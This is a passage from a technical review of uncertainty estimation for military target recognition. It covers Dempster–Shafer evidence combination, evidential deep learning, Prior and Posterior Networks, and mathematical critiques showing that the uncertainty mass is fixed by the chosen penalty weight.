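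The mass on the whole frame fell below both sensors' original values even though they disagreed. Under Dempster's rule, the combined mass on the whole frame can never exceed the lower of the two original values. Mass on the whole frame overlaps every answer, so it never adds to the conflict κ. Multiplying the two values reduces the mass, and dividing by 1 − κ can at most bring it back up to the lower one. An unfamiliar vehicle that makes two sensors contradict each other will therefore not raise the "I do not know" mass.

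The rule also assumes that the reports rest on what Shafer's book calls "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Entering the radar report twice would raise the belief that the target is a tank from 0.6 to 0.84 with no new information. Two recognisers trained on the same images could cause a milder version of this error. Critics objected that Bayesian theory defines independence mathematically while Shafer relied on intuition. Shafer replied that a Bayesian also has to judge, outside the mathematics, whether the way a fact came to light was independent of the question at stake.

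### What defence engineers wanted from it

Belief functions reached artificial intelligence in 1981, when three papers proposed them at one conference. The papers came from Californian laboratories at the aircraft maker Northrop, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the research institute SRI. The SRI paper, *An Inference Technique for Integrating Knowledge from Disparate Sources* (Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler, 1981), presented the approach as more general than Bayesian inference, which it could reproduce when the necessary information was available. In *Evidential reasoning*, Lowrance and Garvey (1983) applied it to multisensor integration because, they argued, a sensor's limited abilities make its output hard to express as simple probabilities. According to Shafer, US intelligence agencies widely adopted a later system by Lowrance that used Dempster's rule to combine analysts' arguments.

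Much of the appeal of Dempster–Shafer theory was that it does not require a prior probability for every type of target. Bayesian fusion needs these before the first report arrives, and a military user may have little basis for choosing them. Dividing the probability evenly is not neutral, because the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. One list in El-Mahassni and White, which was sponsored by Australia's Joint Strike Fighter programme manager, has three friendly, two hostile and three neutral entries. An even prior over the eight entries makes "hostile" 25% likely, while an even prior over the three allegiances makes it 33% likely. Dempster–Shafer theory can represent ignorance by assigning all the mass to the whole frame, which gives "hostile" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 whether the frame contains the eight entries or the three allegiances.

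Sensors also report at different levels of detail. In *Shafer-dempster reasoning with applications to multisensor target identification systems*, Bogler (1987), of Hughes Aircraft, accepted that Bayesian reasoning is optimal when all sensors report at one level, but noted that they often don't. Bogler's examples included a radar warning receiver, a television sight and an infrared search sensor. In *Shafer-Dempster and Bayesian reasoning*, Buede (1988) disputed four of Bogler's points, including the claim that Bayesian fusion forces every sensor to a common level.

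A case from El-Mahassni and White supports Buede on that point. The first sensor assigns a mass of 0.7 to a friendly aircraft of type A, 0.2 to a hostile type B and 0.1 to a neutral type A. The second cannot distinguish friendly from neutral, so it assigns 0.6 to the set of both type A answers and 0.4 to the hostile type B. Dempster's rule gives 0.75 for friendly A, 0.14 for hostile B and 0.11 for neutral A. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers if the first sensor's masses serve as the prior and the second sensor's report has a likelihood of 0.6 under each type A answer and 0.4 under type B. The two approaches differ only when every source leaves some mass on sets of more than one answer.

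*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, applies such sets to targets beyond the horizon, where two tracked objects may pass so close together that the system can no longer tell which is which. Before they cross, one track has mass 0.9 on type A and 0.1 on type B, and the other has the reverse. Keeping the labels would risk a swap and deleting them would discard sensor information, so Farrell combines the reports with an "or" rule, which multiplies their masses and assigns each product to the union of the two sets. Each track then has 0.82 on "A or B" and 0.09 on each type alone, and a later sighting of either track can sharpen the estimate again.

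Both Farrell and the Australian report rely on calculated examples like these, which show how the method behaves but not how often it would identify real targets correctly. The method can also require a lot of computation, because a frame of ten vehicles has 1,024 subsets and each additional vehicle doubles the number.

### Zadeh's counterexample

In a 1984 review of Shafer's book, Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, criticised Dempster's rule for discarding conflict. In his example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and a second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow. Its product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives complete certainty in a tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Likewise, a radar that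 assigns 0.99 to a T-72 and an infrared sensor that assigns 0.99 to a truck would together give complete certainty in a bulldozer if each assigned its remaining 0.01 to a bulldozer.

Defenders of the rule can point out that Bayesian fusion has the same problem. Farrell says it gives the same answer here, and El-Mahassni and White say it gives a similar one when nobody defines the prior information carefully. The problem arises because the first doctor rules out concussion by assigning zero mass to both it and the whole frame, and the second rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only a tumour remains. The conflict of 0.9999 indicates that at least one of them is probably wrong, but a system that passes on only the normalised result discards that information.

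The simplest repair is to stop sensors from ruling anything out completely. Shafer's book included a way to do this called discounting, which multiplies every mass from a source by the source's estimated reliability and moves the remainder to the whole frame. If both doctors are 90% reliable, the fused masses become 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion, 0.01 for tumour and 0.05 for the whole frame. Even 99% reliability cuts the mass on tumour from 1 to about 0.015. Discounting largely resolves the counterexample, but it requires a reliability estimate, and measuring a sensor's reliability on listed vehicles does not show how reliable it is on unlisted ones.

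Other researchers changed how the rule handles conflict. Ronald Yager moved the conflict to the whole frame, while Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed the "or" rule that Farrell uses for crossing tracks. Philippe Smets left it on the empty set, which contains no answers. The rules give the following masses for the tank and truck reports.

| Rule | Tank | Truck | Tank or truck | Whole frame | Empty set |
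|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Yager | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Smets | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Yager's rule comes closest to what an operator might expect, since disagreement between sources increases the belief assigned to "I do not know". However, the result can change with the order in which three or more reports are fused. The "or" rule is safe even if only one source is reliable, but if a single jammed sensor reports total ignorance, the fused result is also total ignorance, whatever the other sensors found.

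Researchers have continued to argue over whether Zadeh exposed a bad rule or a badly described problem. *Zadeh Example*, a software tutorial, restates the diagnosis as a small network of linked beliefs, and Dempster's rule then gives the same sensible result as the "or" rule. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to combine the two doctors' masses physically, and say its output clearly invalidates Dempster's result. Their experiment shows how one circuit combines its inputs, but whether a radar and an infrared sensor behave like that circuit probably depends on why the two sensors disagree.

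### Vehicles outside the frame

All these rules except Smets's assume a closed world, in which the frame contains the right answer. Belief in the whole frame is always 1, so the mass on it means "one of these, but I do not know which" rather than "none of these". An unlisted vehicle has no place in the frame, and El-Mahassni and White warn that treating an incomplete list as complete could lead a force to fire on its own side.

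Adding an entry called "other" allows mass to be assigned to unlisted vehicles, but does not supply evidence for them. In the tank and truck example, "other" would have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.29, the same as the troop carrier, which neither sensor reported. Belief in "other" could rise only if a sensor reported evidence for it, and a recogniser trained only on listed vehicles has no examples to learn that evidence from.

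Smets's version, the transferable belief model, allows an open world. Farrell interprets mass on the empty set as belief that the truth lies outside the list. For Zadeh's patient, the model puts 0.0001 on tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set, so the patient probably has an illness that neither doctor considered. For the vehicle that resembles a tank on radar and a truck in infrared, the mass on the empty set is 0.30.

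That interpretation is generous, because conflict has more ordinary causes, such as one sensor misreading a listed vehicle or the two sensors observing different vehicles. The empty-set mass also never decreases as reports arrive, because the intersection of the empty set with any other set is empty. In one of the Australian examples, two sensors produce an empty-set mass of 0.54, and a conflicting report from a third raises it to 0.82. A fixed threshold would therefore flag more listed vehicles the longer the sensors watched them.

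The opposite error is harder to fix. If an unlisted tank looks like a T-72 to both sensors and each assigns 0.9 to T-72, there is no conflict, so the empty set gets no mass and belief in the wrong label rises to 0.99. Deep ensembles fail in the same way when all their members agree on the wrong label.

Choosing a single label can also undo the open-world assumption. Smets converts masses into probabilities with the pignistic transformation, which divides the mass on each set equally among its members, then divides every result by one minus the empty-set mass. For Zadeh's patient, this gives tumour a probability of 0.0001/0.0001, or 1, as Dempster's rule did. El-Mahassni and White note more generally that this step treats the world as closed again. A system meant to reject unlisted vehicles must therefore check the empty-set mass before the conversion.

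The choice of conversion matters even in a closed world. El-Mahassni and White applied four published methods to the same fused masses. Two gave the friendly aircraft the highest probability, at 0.42 and 0.43, another gave the hostile one the highest, at 0.51, and the last gave friendly, hostile and neutral 0.33 each.

With a single recogniser, no second report can conflict with the first, so the empty set gets no mass unless the recogniser puts it there itself. The evidential network in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) puts mass only on the single labels and the whole frame, so the empty set gets none. It uses subjective logic, a variant of Dempster–Shafer theory that ties masses to a Dirichlet distribution.

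## How evidential networks turn evidence into an uncertainty score

An evidential network outputs one non-negative number, called evidence, for each listed vehicle type. The uncertainty score is high when the total evidence is low. The rules for converting evidence into uncertainty come from Audun Jøsang's subjective logic. Computing the score takes only one pass through one network.

### From belief masses to a Dirichlet distribution

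In subjective logic, an opinion about K mutually exclusive answers has three parts. Belief masses b₁ to b_K support single answers, and an uncertainty mass u supports no answer in particular. Base rates a₁ to a_K give the probability of each answer before any evidence arrives. The masses add up to one:

u + b₁ + … + b_K = 1

The general theory also allows mass on sets of answers, but most evidential networks leave these sets out, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*. A network for ten vehicle types then computes only eleven masses, but it cannot represent the belief that a vehicle is tracked and of unknown type.

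The probability of answer k is its belief plus its share of the uncertainty:

P_k = b_k + a_k u

With equal base rates, each answer gets an equal share of u, as in Smets's pignistic transformation when the empty set has no mass.

A softmax network outputs a single list of class probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution covers every possible list p = (p₁, …, p_K) and gives each one a density proportional to

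p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

The parameters α₁ to α_K are positive, and S is their sum. The average probability of class k is α_k/S. If every parameter is 1, the density is the same for all lists of class probabilities, which represents complete ignorance. Multiplying all the parameters by ten leaves the average probabilities unchanged but makes the distribution narrower around them.

The parameters behave like counts. If someone starts with all of them at 1 and observes 40 examples of the first class, Bayes' rule raises α₁ to 41 and leaves the others alone. Jøsang's mapping uses this to link opinions and distributions. With equal base rates and a prior weight of K, it is

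α_k = K b_k / u + 1

Each opinion with some uncertainty therefore corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution.

### From an image to an uncertainty mass

Sensoy and colleagues made a neural network output such an opinion by replacing its softmax layer with ReLU units, which cannot produce negative numbers. The calculation for one image then has four steps:

- the network outputs the evidence e₁ to e_K
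- each Dirichlet parameter is α_k = e_k + 1
- the sum of the parameters is S = e₁ + … + e_K + K
- the belief in class k is e_k/S, its expected probability is α_k/S, and the uncertainty mass is u = K/S

Their worked example has ten classes, with a belief of 0.8 in one and none in the rest. The remaining 0.2 is the uncertainty mass, so S, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, is 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the favoured class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. That class has a Dirichlet parameter of 41, and the other nine each have a parameter of 1. The favoured class's expected probability is 41/50, or 0.82, which is its belief plus a tenth of the uncertainty mass.

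The same arithmetic gives the following results for other amounts of evidence in a ten-class recogniser.

| Evidence | S | Uncertainty mass | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 40 for T-72 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 20 each for T-72 and BMP-2 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| 4 for each of the ten types | 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The uncertainty mass depends only on the total evidence, so it is 0.20 in the last three rows even though the evidence conflicts in two of them. Gao and colleagues call a lack of evidence "vacuity" and conflicting evidence "dissonance". An unlisted vehicle with some features of a T-72 and some of a BMP-2 could produce plenty of evidence for both. A threshold on u would fail to flag that vehicle, but a threshold on entropy might flag it.

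The uncertainty mass, which is not an error rate, also depends on the number of target types on the list. With 20 listed types instead of ten, 40 units of evidence would give u = 20/60, or 0.33. Engineers who add vehicles to a recogniser's list therefore need to set its threshold again.

Evidence preserves the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For the two sets of logits that gave the same softmax probability of 0.978, ReLU units produce 6 and 2 units of evidence, giving uncertainty masses of 0.63 and 0.83. This helps only if training makes the total evidence meaningful. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) points out that the usual cross-entropy loss does not make it meaningful, because the loss depends only on the average probabilities, and S can take any value without changing them.

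### Training the network to produce evidence

No dataset records how much evidence an image ought to provide. Sensoy and colleagues therefore designed a loss that needs only the correct label. Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let p̂_k be the expected probability α_k/S. The loss for one image is the average squared distance between y and a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution:

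L = Σ (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1)

The first sum measures error and the second measures variance, which shrinks as S grows. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the error term is always larger than the variance term, which they take to mean that fitting the labels has priority over reducing the variance. They chose the squared error because the two logarithmic losses they tried produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results, and they left the theoretical explanation to later work.

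The formula gives these values for a training image of a listed T-72 in a ten-class recogniser:

| Evidence | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| 40 for T-72 | 0.042 |
| 90 for T-72 | 0.011 |
| 40 for BMP-2 | 1.64 |

More evidence for the right label always lowers the loss. If the network cannot identify the right label, producing no evidence gives a lower loss than producing a lot of evidence for a wrong one.

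A network can still produce some misleading evidence after this training. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0, but some sixes contain the same circle. If such sixes are rare, weakening the response to circles would increase the loss on zeros more than it would reduce the loss on sixes, so the network continues to give some evidence for 0 when it processes such a six.

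A penalty counteracts this. For each training image, the software removes the evidence for the correct class and measures how far the remaining Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The full loss is

L + λ_t · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where α̃ is the list of parameters with the correct class reset to 1. The weight λ_t is t/10 in training epoch t, up to a maximum of 1, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Sensoy and colleagues increase it gradually because a strong penalty at the start could make the network give up on images that it might later learn to classify.

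At full weight, the penalty adds 13.4 to the loss when the network assigns 40 units of evidence to BMP-2 on an image of a T-72. This is about eight times the squared-error part of the loss. The penalty is zero if the 40 units go to the correct label instead.

### No unfamiliar images in the loss

Both parts of the loss use only correctly labelled images of listed vehicles. They raise evidence for the right label and lower it for wrong ones, but do not specify what should happen when no label is right. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, write several such losses in one general form that includes a term for OOD images. That term has zero weight in the loss from Sensoy and colleagues.

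Whether an evidential network produces low evidence for an unfamiliar vehicle therefore depends on how it generalises. Evidence comes from learned patterns, so an image without those patterns should produce little. However, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) warn in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of these methods, that ordinary training does not encourage this behaviour in Dirichlet networks.

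An unlisted tank may well contain the learned patterns, such as a turret and a long gun, and nothing in the loss prevents them from producing evidence for "T-72". The ReLU analysis by Hein and colleagues suggests a further problem far from the training data, because each output eventually follows a straight line as the image's pixel values are scaled up. If any of these lines slopes upwards, the evidence grows without limit and the uncertainty mass falls towards zero. If none does, the evidence stays bounded and may vanish as intended.

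### The experiments of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues tested their method with LeNet, a small image-recognition network. They first trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and showed it letters from notMNIST. It classified 99.3% of the digits correctly, as did a deep ensemble, while Monte Carlo dropout classified 99.5% correctly. On the letters, its class probabilities had much higher entropy than those of the other methods, which is desirable because none of the digit labels is correct for a letter.

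For a harder test, they trained a larger LeNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), then tested it on the other five (aeroplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer). The evidential network was 83% accurate on the familiar classes, compared with 84% for dropout, 79% for the ensemble and 76% for a standard softmax network. It again had the highest entropy on the unfamiliar classes.

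They also rotated an image of the digit 1 through 180 degrees. A softmax network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability in both ranges. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. Like Gal and Ghahramani's similar demonstration, this one uses a single digit and tests covariate shift.

Sensoy and colleagues reported the letter and CIFAR-10 results as curves of entropy on unfamiliar images, without an AUROC or a false-alarm rate. A network that gave every image maximum entropy, familiar or not, would produce a perfect curve. Separate plots showed that accuracy on familiar images rose as the uncertainty threshold became stricter, so the evidential network did not give every image the same uncertainty. But the plots did not show how many familiar images a threshold would reject to catch a given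 share of the unfamiliar ones, which matters for rejecting targets.

They also compared the methods by entropy, because only the evidential network produces an uncertainty mass. This was fair to the other methods, but it left the evidential network's own score untested on unfamiliar classes. The comparison may also have favoured the evidential network, because adding 1 to the evidence for every class flattens its probabilities and so raises its entropy. Even with 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the entropy is 0.87 nats out of a possible 2.30.

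None of these tests closely resembles telling two armoured vehicles apart. The most similar pair in the CIFAR-10 experiment was the truck, which the network had learned, and the automobile, which it had not. The published curve combines automobiles with birds, cats, deer and aeroplanes, so the result for that pair is unknown. A tank missing from the training data probably has more in common with a T-72 than an automobile has with a truck. A closer test would train the network on all but one type of tank and report the missed detections and false alarms for that type alone.

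### Prior Networks: training on unfamiliar images

Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales also introduced in 2018, are trained on both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The loss measures the KL divergence from a target Dirichlet distribution, which is sharp and centred near the correct label for familiar images, and flat, with every parameter at 1, for OOD images. This explicitly trains the network to give low evidence on the chosen OOD images.

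The designer must choose the sharp target and the OOD images. Malinin and Gales set the sum S for familiar images to 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, which would correspond to uncertainty masses of 0.01 and 0.1. For the digits, their OOD images were synthetic digits generated to lie near the edge of the real ones. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

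They reported AUROC values for several unfamiliar datasets. The table gives the best value each method achieved with any of its scores after training on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Standard network | Monte Carlo dropout | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, also used to train the Prior Network | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.958 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.985 |
| LSUN, a separate photograph dataset | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
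| TinyImageNet, everyday objects | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The Prior Network did better even on datasets that were not used in its training, although its error rate on familiar images was slightly higher, at 8.5% compared with 8.0%. The comparison is unequal because only the Prior Network was trained on OOD photographs.

The choice of score could matter as much as the choice of network. Malinin and Gales added strong noise to handwritten digits, which made the classes hard to distinguish, and used characters from Omniglot, another handwriting dataset, as unfamiliar inputs. With the noise, the AUROC of the standard network's entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584. The Prior Network scored only 0.223 with mutual information, well below guessing, but 0.998 with differential entropy. Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution itself is, and is highest when the distribution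 is flat.

Detection was hardest on the dataset most similar to the training data. For a network trained on MNIST digits, this was SEMEION, another set of handwritten digits, where the Prior Network's best AUROC was 0.997 and the standard network's was 0.929. SEMEION contains the same ten digits as MNIST, so this result measures sensitivity to covariate shift.

How well the training carries over depends on which OOD images are used in it. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) trained Prior Networks on MNIST digits, with either random noise or pictures of clothing as the OOD data. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking for which 100% is perfect. The score from random guessing depends on the mix of familiar and OOD images, so these values are not comparable with an AUROC.

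| OOD data used in training | Score on clothing | Score on Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 72% | 54% |
| Clothing | 100% | 78% |

Training on clothing solved the problem of detecting clothing but helped much less with characters. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also reports that OOD training images improve uncertainty scores considerably, but the results depend critically on which images the designer chooses. It identifies samples close to the familiar data as the main challenge, which for a target recogniser would be images of other armoured vehicles. An engineer who has such images can train on them, but the benefit may not extend to a tank that was not among them.

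Another technical weakness of Prior Networks is that they can produce Dirichlet parameters below 1, for which S no longer works as a count of observations. This can happen because Prior Networks output the parameters directly, whereas the network of Sensoy and colleagues adds 1 to its output (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*). If all ten parameters were 0.5, the formula K/S would give an uncertainty mass of 2.

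Researchers have tried to avoid the need for real OOD images. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (2021) describes a later method by Sensoy and others that generates substitutes. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them, produces altered versions of the training images, and the classifier trains on these as well. Ulmer and colleagues also describe distillation, in which a single Dirichlet network learns to imitate the spread of an ensemble's answers. This requires training the whole ensemble first, but only one network has to run afterwards. If the ensemble's members agree on a wrong label, the single network learns to reproduce that agreement.

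### Posterior Networks: counting nearby training images

The Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues does not let the network choose the amount of evidence freely. An encoder, which is itself a neural network, reduces the image to a short list of features, z. For each class, a normalising flow estimates how densely the training images of that class are packed around z. A normalising flow is a model that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps, so its density always integrates to 1. The evidence for class k is

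e_k = N_k · p(z | k)

where N_k is the number of training images of that class and p(z | k) is the density. Each Dirichlet parameter is again the evidence plus 1.

Suppose a ten-class recogniser has 300 training images of the T-72, and only that class has any density near the new image. A density of 0.2 gives 60 units of evidence and an uncertainty mass of 0.14, whereas a density of 0.001 gives 0.3 units and an uncertainty mass of 0.97. Because each density integrates to 1, the total evidence for a class over the whole feature space equals its number of training images. High evidence in one region therefore means low evidence elsewhere, so training requires no OOD images.

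The test most similar to encountering an unlisted vehicle used Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example and 11 classes. Charpentier and colleagues removed two classes from training and treated them as unfamiliar. The Posterior Network scored 89%, again measured by the precision–recall curve, compared with 51% for a deep ensemble, 41% for Monte Carlo dropout and 38% for the better type of Prior Network. Its score fell to 31% without the normalising flow, so the high score depended on the density estimate.

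The test had the right structure, since the missing classes came from the same source as the known ones, but it used tables of measurements instead of images. Results on photographs were less consistent. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers scored between 58% and 78%, depending on the encoder. The Prior Networks in these comparisons also had only random noise as OOD data, which helps much less than the CIFAR-100 photographs that Malinin and Gales used.

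Posterior Networks were far better on extreme inputs. Charpentier and colleagues trained the networks on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then tested them on images with values from 0 to 255. Posterior Networks trained on digits scored 100%, while Prior Networks trained with noise scored about 9%. The density estimate thus prevented the overconfidence that a direct output allows far from the training data. However, a simple check on the pixel range would also reject these inputs.

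An unlisted tank is a harder case, because the density estimate can use only the features that the encoder supplies. Charpentier and colleagues use a small number of features relevant to the classification task. This makes densities easier to estimate, but the encoder may discard details that do not help to separate the listed vehicles. Ulmer and colleagues describe this as "feature collapse", in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs end up with similar features. They also cite evidence that networks may detect unfamiliar objects by the absence of known features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a network could fail to flag an unlisted tank that has every feature the encoder associates with a T-72.

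More training data could then make the error worse. If the unlisted tank falls where the density for "T-72" is 0.2, it gets the same 60 units of evidence as a real T-72 at that point. Doubling the T-72 images to 600 without changing the density would raise the evidence to 120 and cut the uncertainty mass from 0.14 to 0.08.

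## Mathematical analyses of what evidential training learns

Four papers published between 2022 and 2024 concluded that training does not make an evidential network's uncertainty mass a measure of how much the training images revealed about a vehicle, although the last paper also found errors in the proofs of the first. Most of the mathematics concerns familiar images, because the usual evidential losses are computed only on those.

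### Certainty after ten tosses

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements for a network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities. Its uncertainty should fall on average, and never rise, as training data grow. With unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probabilities. They checked evidential losses against these requirements on a very simple task, repeated tosses of one coin.

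Without a penalty, minimising the losses drives a network's uncertainty about the probabilities to zero, however little data it has. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, so the average loss over several candidate probabilities is never lower than the loss at their average. Spreading belief over several probabilities therefore never reduces the loss. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the network minimises the loss by putting all its belief on a probability of 0.7, which takes infinite evidence. It does the same after 700,000 heads in a million tosses.

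To prevent this, evidential losses include a penalty equal to a weight λ multiplied by the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution. Bengs and colleagues argued that the penalty does not solve the problem, because the predicted distribution never settles on the truth if λ is too large and collapses to a point as before if λ is too small. They attributed this to the loss applying the penalty to every training example. A Bayesian prior counts once for the whole dataset, so its influence fades as data accumulate, but the influence of a penalty on each example does not. An engineer could lower λ as the dataset grows, but that choice would then determine the uncertainty.

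Shen and colleagues found that two of the three proofs contain an error. Both treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0, when it is minus infinity. A uniform distribution on an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which falls to minus infinity as w shrinks to 0. The penalty rises as entropy falls, so a single point incurs an infinite penalty at any positive weight λ. No positive weight therefore lets the distribution collapse to a point, so the claim about small weights is wrong. The claim that large weights keep the distribution from converging to the truth extends to every positive weight.

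The simulation in the 2022 paper also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that uncertainty does not decrease with more data. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the reported uncertainty fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for a flat distribution. The values depend largely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 6.53 bits. This pattern would arise if the software applied the penalty once for the whole dataset, so the simulation probably did not test the loss that the paper criticises.

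### No reward for an honest spread

The 2022 results applied to existing losses and left open whether a better one could exist. A loss is a proper scoring rule if nobody can lower their expected loss by reporting something other than what they believe, and it is strictly proper if every other report is worse. Cross-entropy and squared error are strictly proper for ordinary class probabilities, which is why training with them can produce accurate probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss does the same for a distribution over class probabilities.

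No loss that compares a reported distribution over probabilities with one observed label is strictly proper, which would require each observer's actual belief to be the single report with the lowest expected loss. Suppose one observer is certain that the probability of "T-72" for a blurred image is 0.5, and another considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both expect the label to be "T-72" half the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. The loss therefore cannot make a narrow distribution the single best report for the first observer and a flat distribution the single best report for the second.

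Bengs and colleagues go further, claiming a theorem that a loss cannot be proper, let alone strictly proper, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss falls whenever the average probability of the observed label rises. The second is that it penalises very concentrated predictions, as they say the loss of Sensoy and colleagues does. They concede that these conditions do not cover every possible loss, and conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

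The theorem looks too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the average probability meets the condition about rising averages, and an honest report minimises its expected value. But every other distribution with the same average minimises it too, so this exception does not train a network to report the right spread, and the theorem's practical conclusion still holds.

According to Bengs and colleagues, the likely cause is that training data contain labels, not probabilities. Learning a spread in the ordinary way would require several different sets of true probabilities for the same image, but each image has only one. They infer that epistemic uncertainty needs a prior, which then influences the answer. Shen and colleagues consider the result of limited use because it covers only losses that compare a distribution with a label. If engineers can compute a sensible target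 distribution in some other way, a network can learn to match it.

### Comparison with a hundred retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a reference distribution for judging whether a reported spread is wrong. To obtain it, one would collect many fresh training sets of the same size from the same source, train an ordinary classifier on each, and record the distribution of the probabilities that the classifiers give for one image. This is the same frequentist view that Jain and Bates took of ensembles. Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference as the one true uncertainty, since it depends on the choice of network, loss and training algorithm.

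They then proved three results about how evidential training departs from this reference:

- Some losses score only the average of the network's distribution. Dirichlet distributions with parameters (2, 2) and (20, 20) have the same average, so such a loss cannot choose between them and the spread is arbitrary.
- Other losses, including the one from 2018, average the score over the distribution. Without a penalty, a single point minimises them, which extends the coin result to networks that take images as input.
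- With the penalty, for any source of data, there is some weight λ and some input for which the learned distribution differs from the reference.

The result about the penalty does not rule out a weight that comes close to the reference. Its proof shows that λ fixes the total uncertainty that the network may assign across all its training images, which Jürgens and colleagues call an "uncertainty budget". That budget need not equal the uncertainty that retraining would reveal.

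Their simulation used a single number as input, between 0 and 0.5 in training, and two classes whose true probabilities varied smoothly with the input. They retrained an ordinary network 100 times to estimate the reference, then trained evidential networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Without the penalty, the 95% intervals of the network that averages the score had almost no width. With λ = 0.01 they were wider but still far from the reference, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Changing λ between 0.001 and 0.5 did not bring them noticeably closer. The region without training data is the most relevant to an unlisted vehicle, although a problem with one input and two classes is much simpler than classifying radar images.

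### A fixed target that the engineer chooses

Shen and colleagues replaced these separate results with a formula for what training aims at. The derivation is short when the loss uses cross-entropy. Let η_k be the true probability of class k for an image, and let Q, with density q, be the network's distribution over lists of class probabilities p. Averaged over the labels that the image could have, the loss is

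E_Q[−Σ η_k ln p_k] + λ KL(Q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The flat Dirichlet distribution has a constant density, so the KL term is E_Q[ln q(p)] plus a constant. Taking λ outside the brackets gives

λ E_Q[ln q(p) − Σ (η_k/λ) ln p_k] + constant

The sum in the brackets is the logarithm of the product of all the p_k^(η_k/λ). Apart from a constant factor, that product is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The whole loss is therefore λ times the KL divergence from Q to that distribution, plus a constant. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match, which means that

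α_k = 1 + η_k/λ

The class probabilities η_k add up to one, so the total evidence is 1/λ and the uncertainty mass is

u = K / (K + 1/λ)

The formula does not include the number of training images. The table gives the results for a ten-class recogniser. The last column applies to a clear image, for which one label is certainly right.

| Weight λ | Total evidence | Uncertainty mass | Probability of the right label |
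|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Training with λ = 0.01 tends to give an uncertainty mass of 0.09 on familiar vehicles, whether there are 300 images of each type or 300,000. With λ = 0.1, the same images would give 0.5. The uncertainty mass is also the same for clear and ambiguous images. If an image could equally well show a BTR-60 or a BTR-70, the evidence with λ = 0.01 is 50 for each, and the uncertainty mass is still 0.09. The final column shows that λ also distorts the class probabilities, so estimates of aleatoric uncertainty based on them depend on a training setting, when they should depend only on the images.

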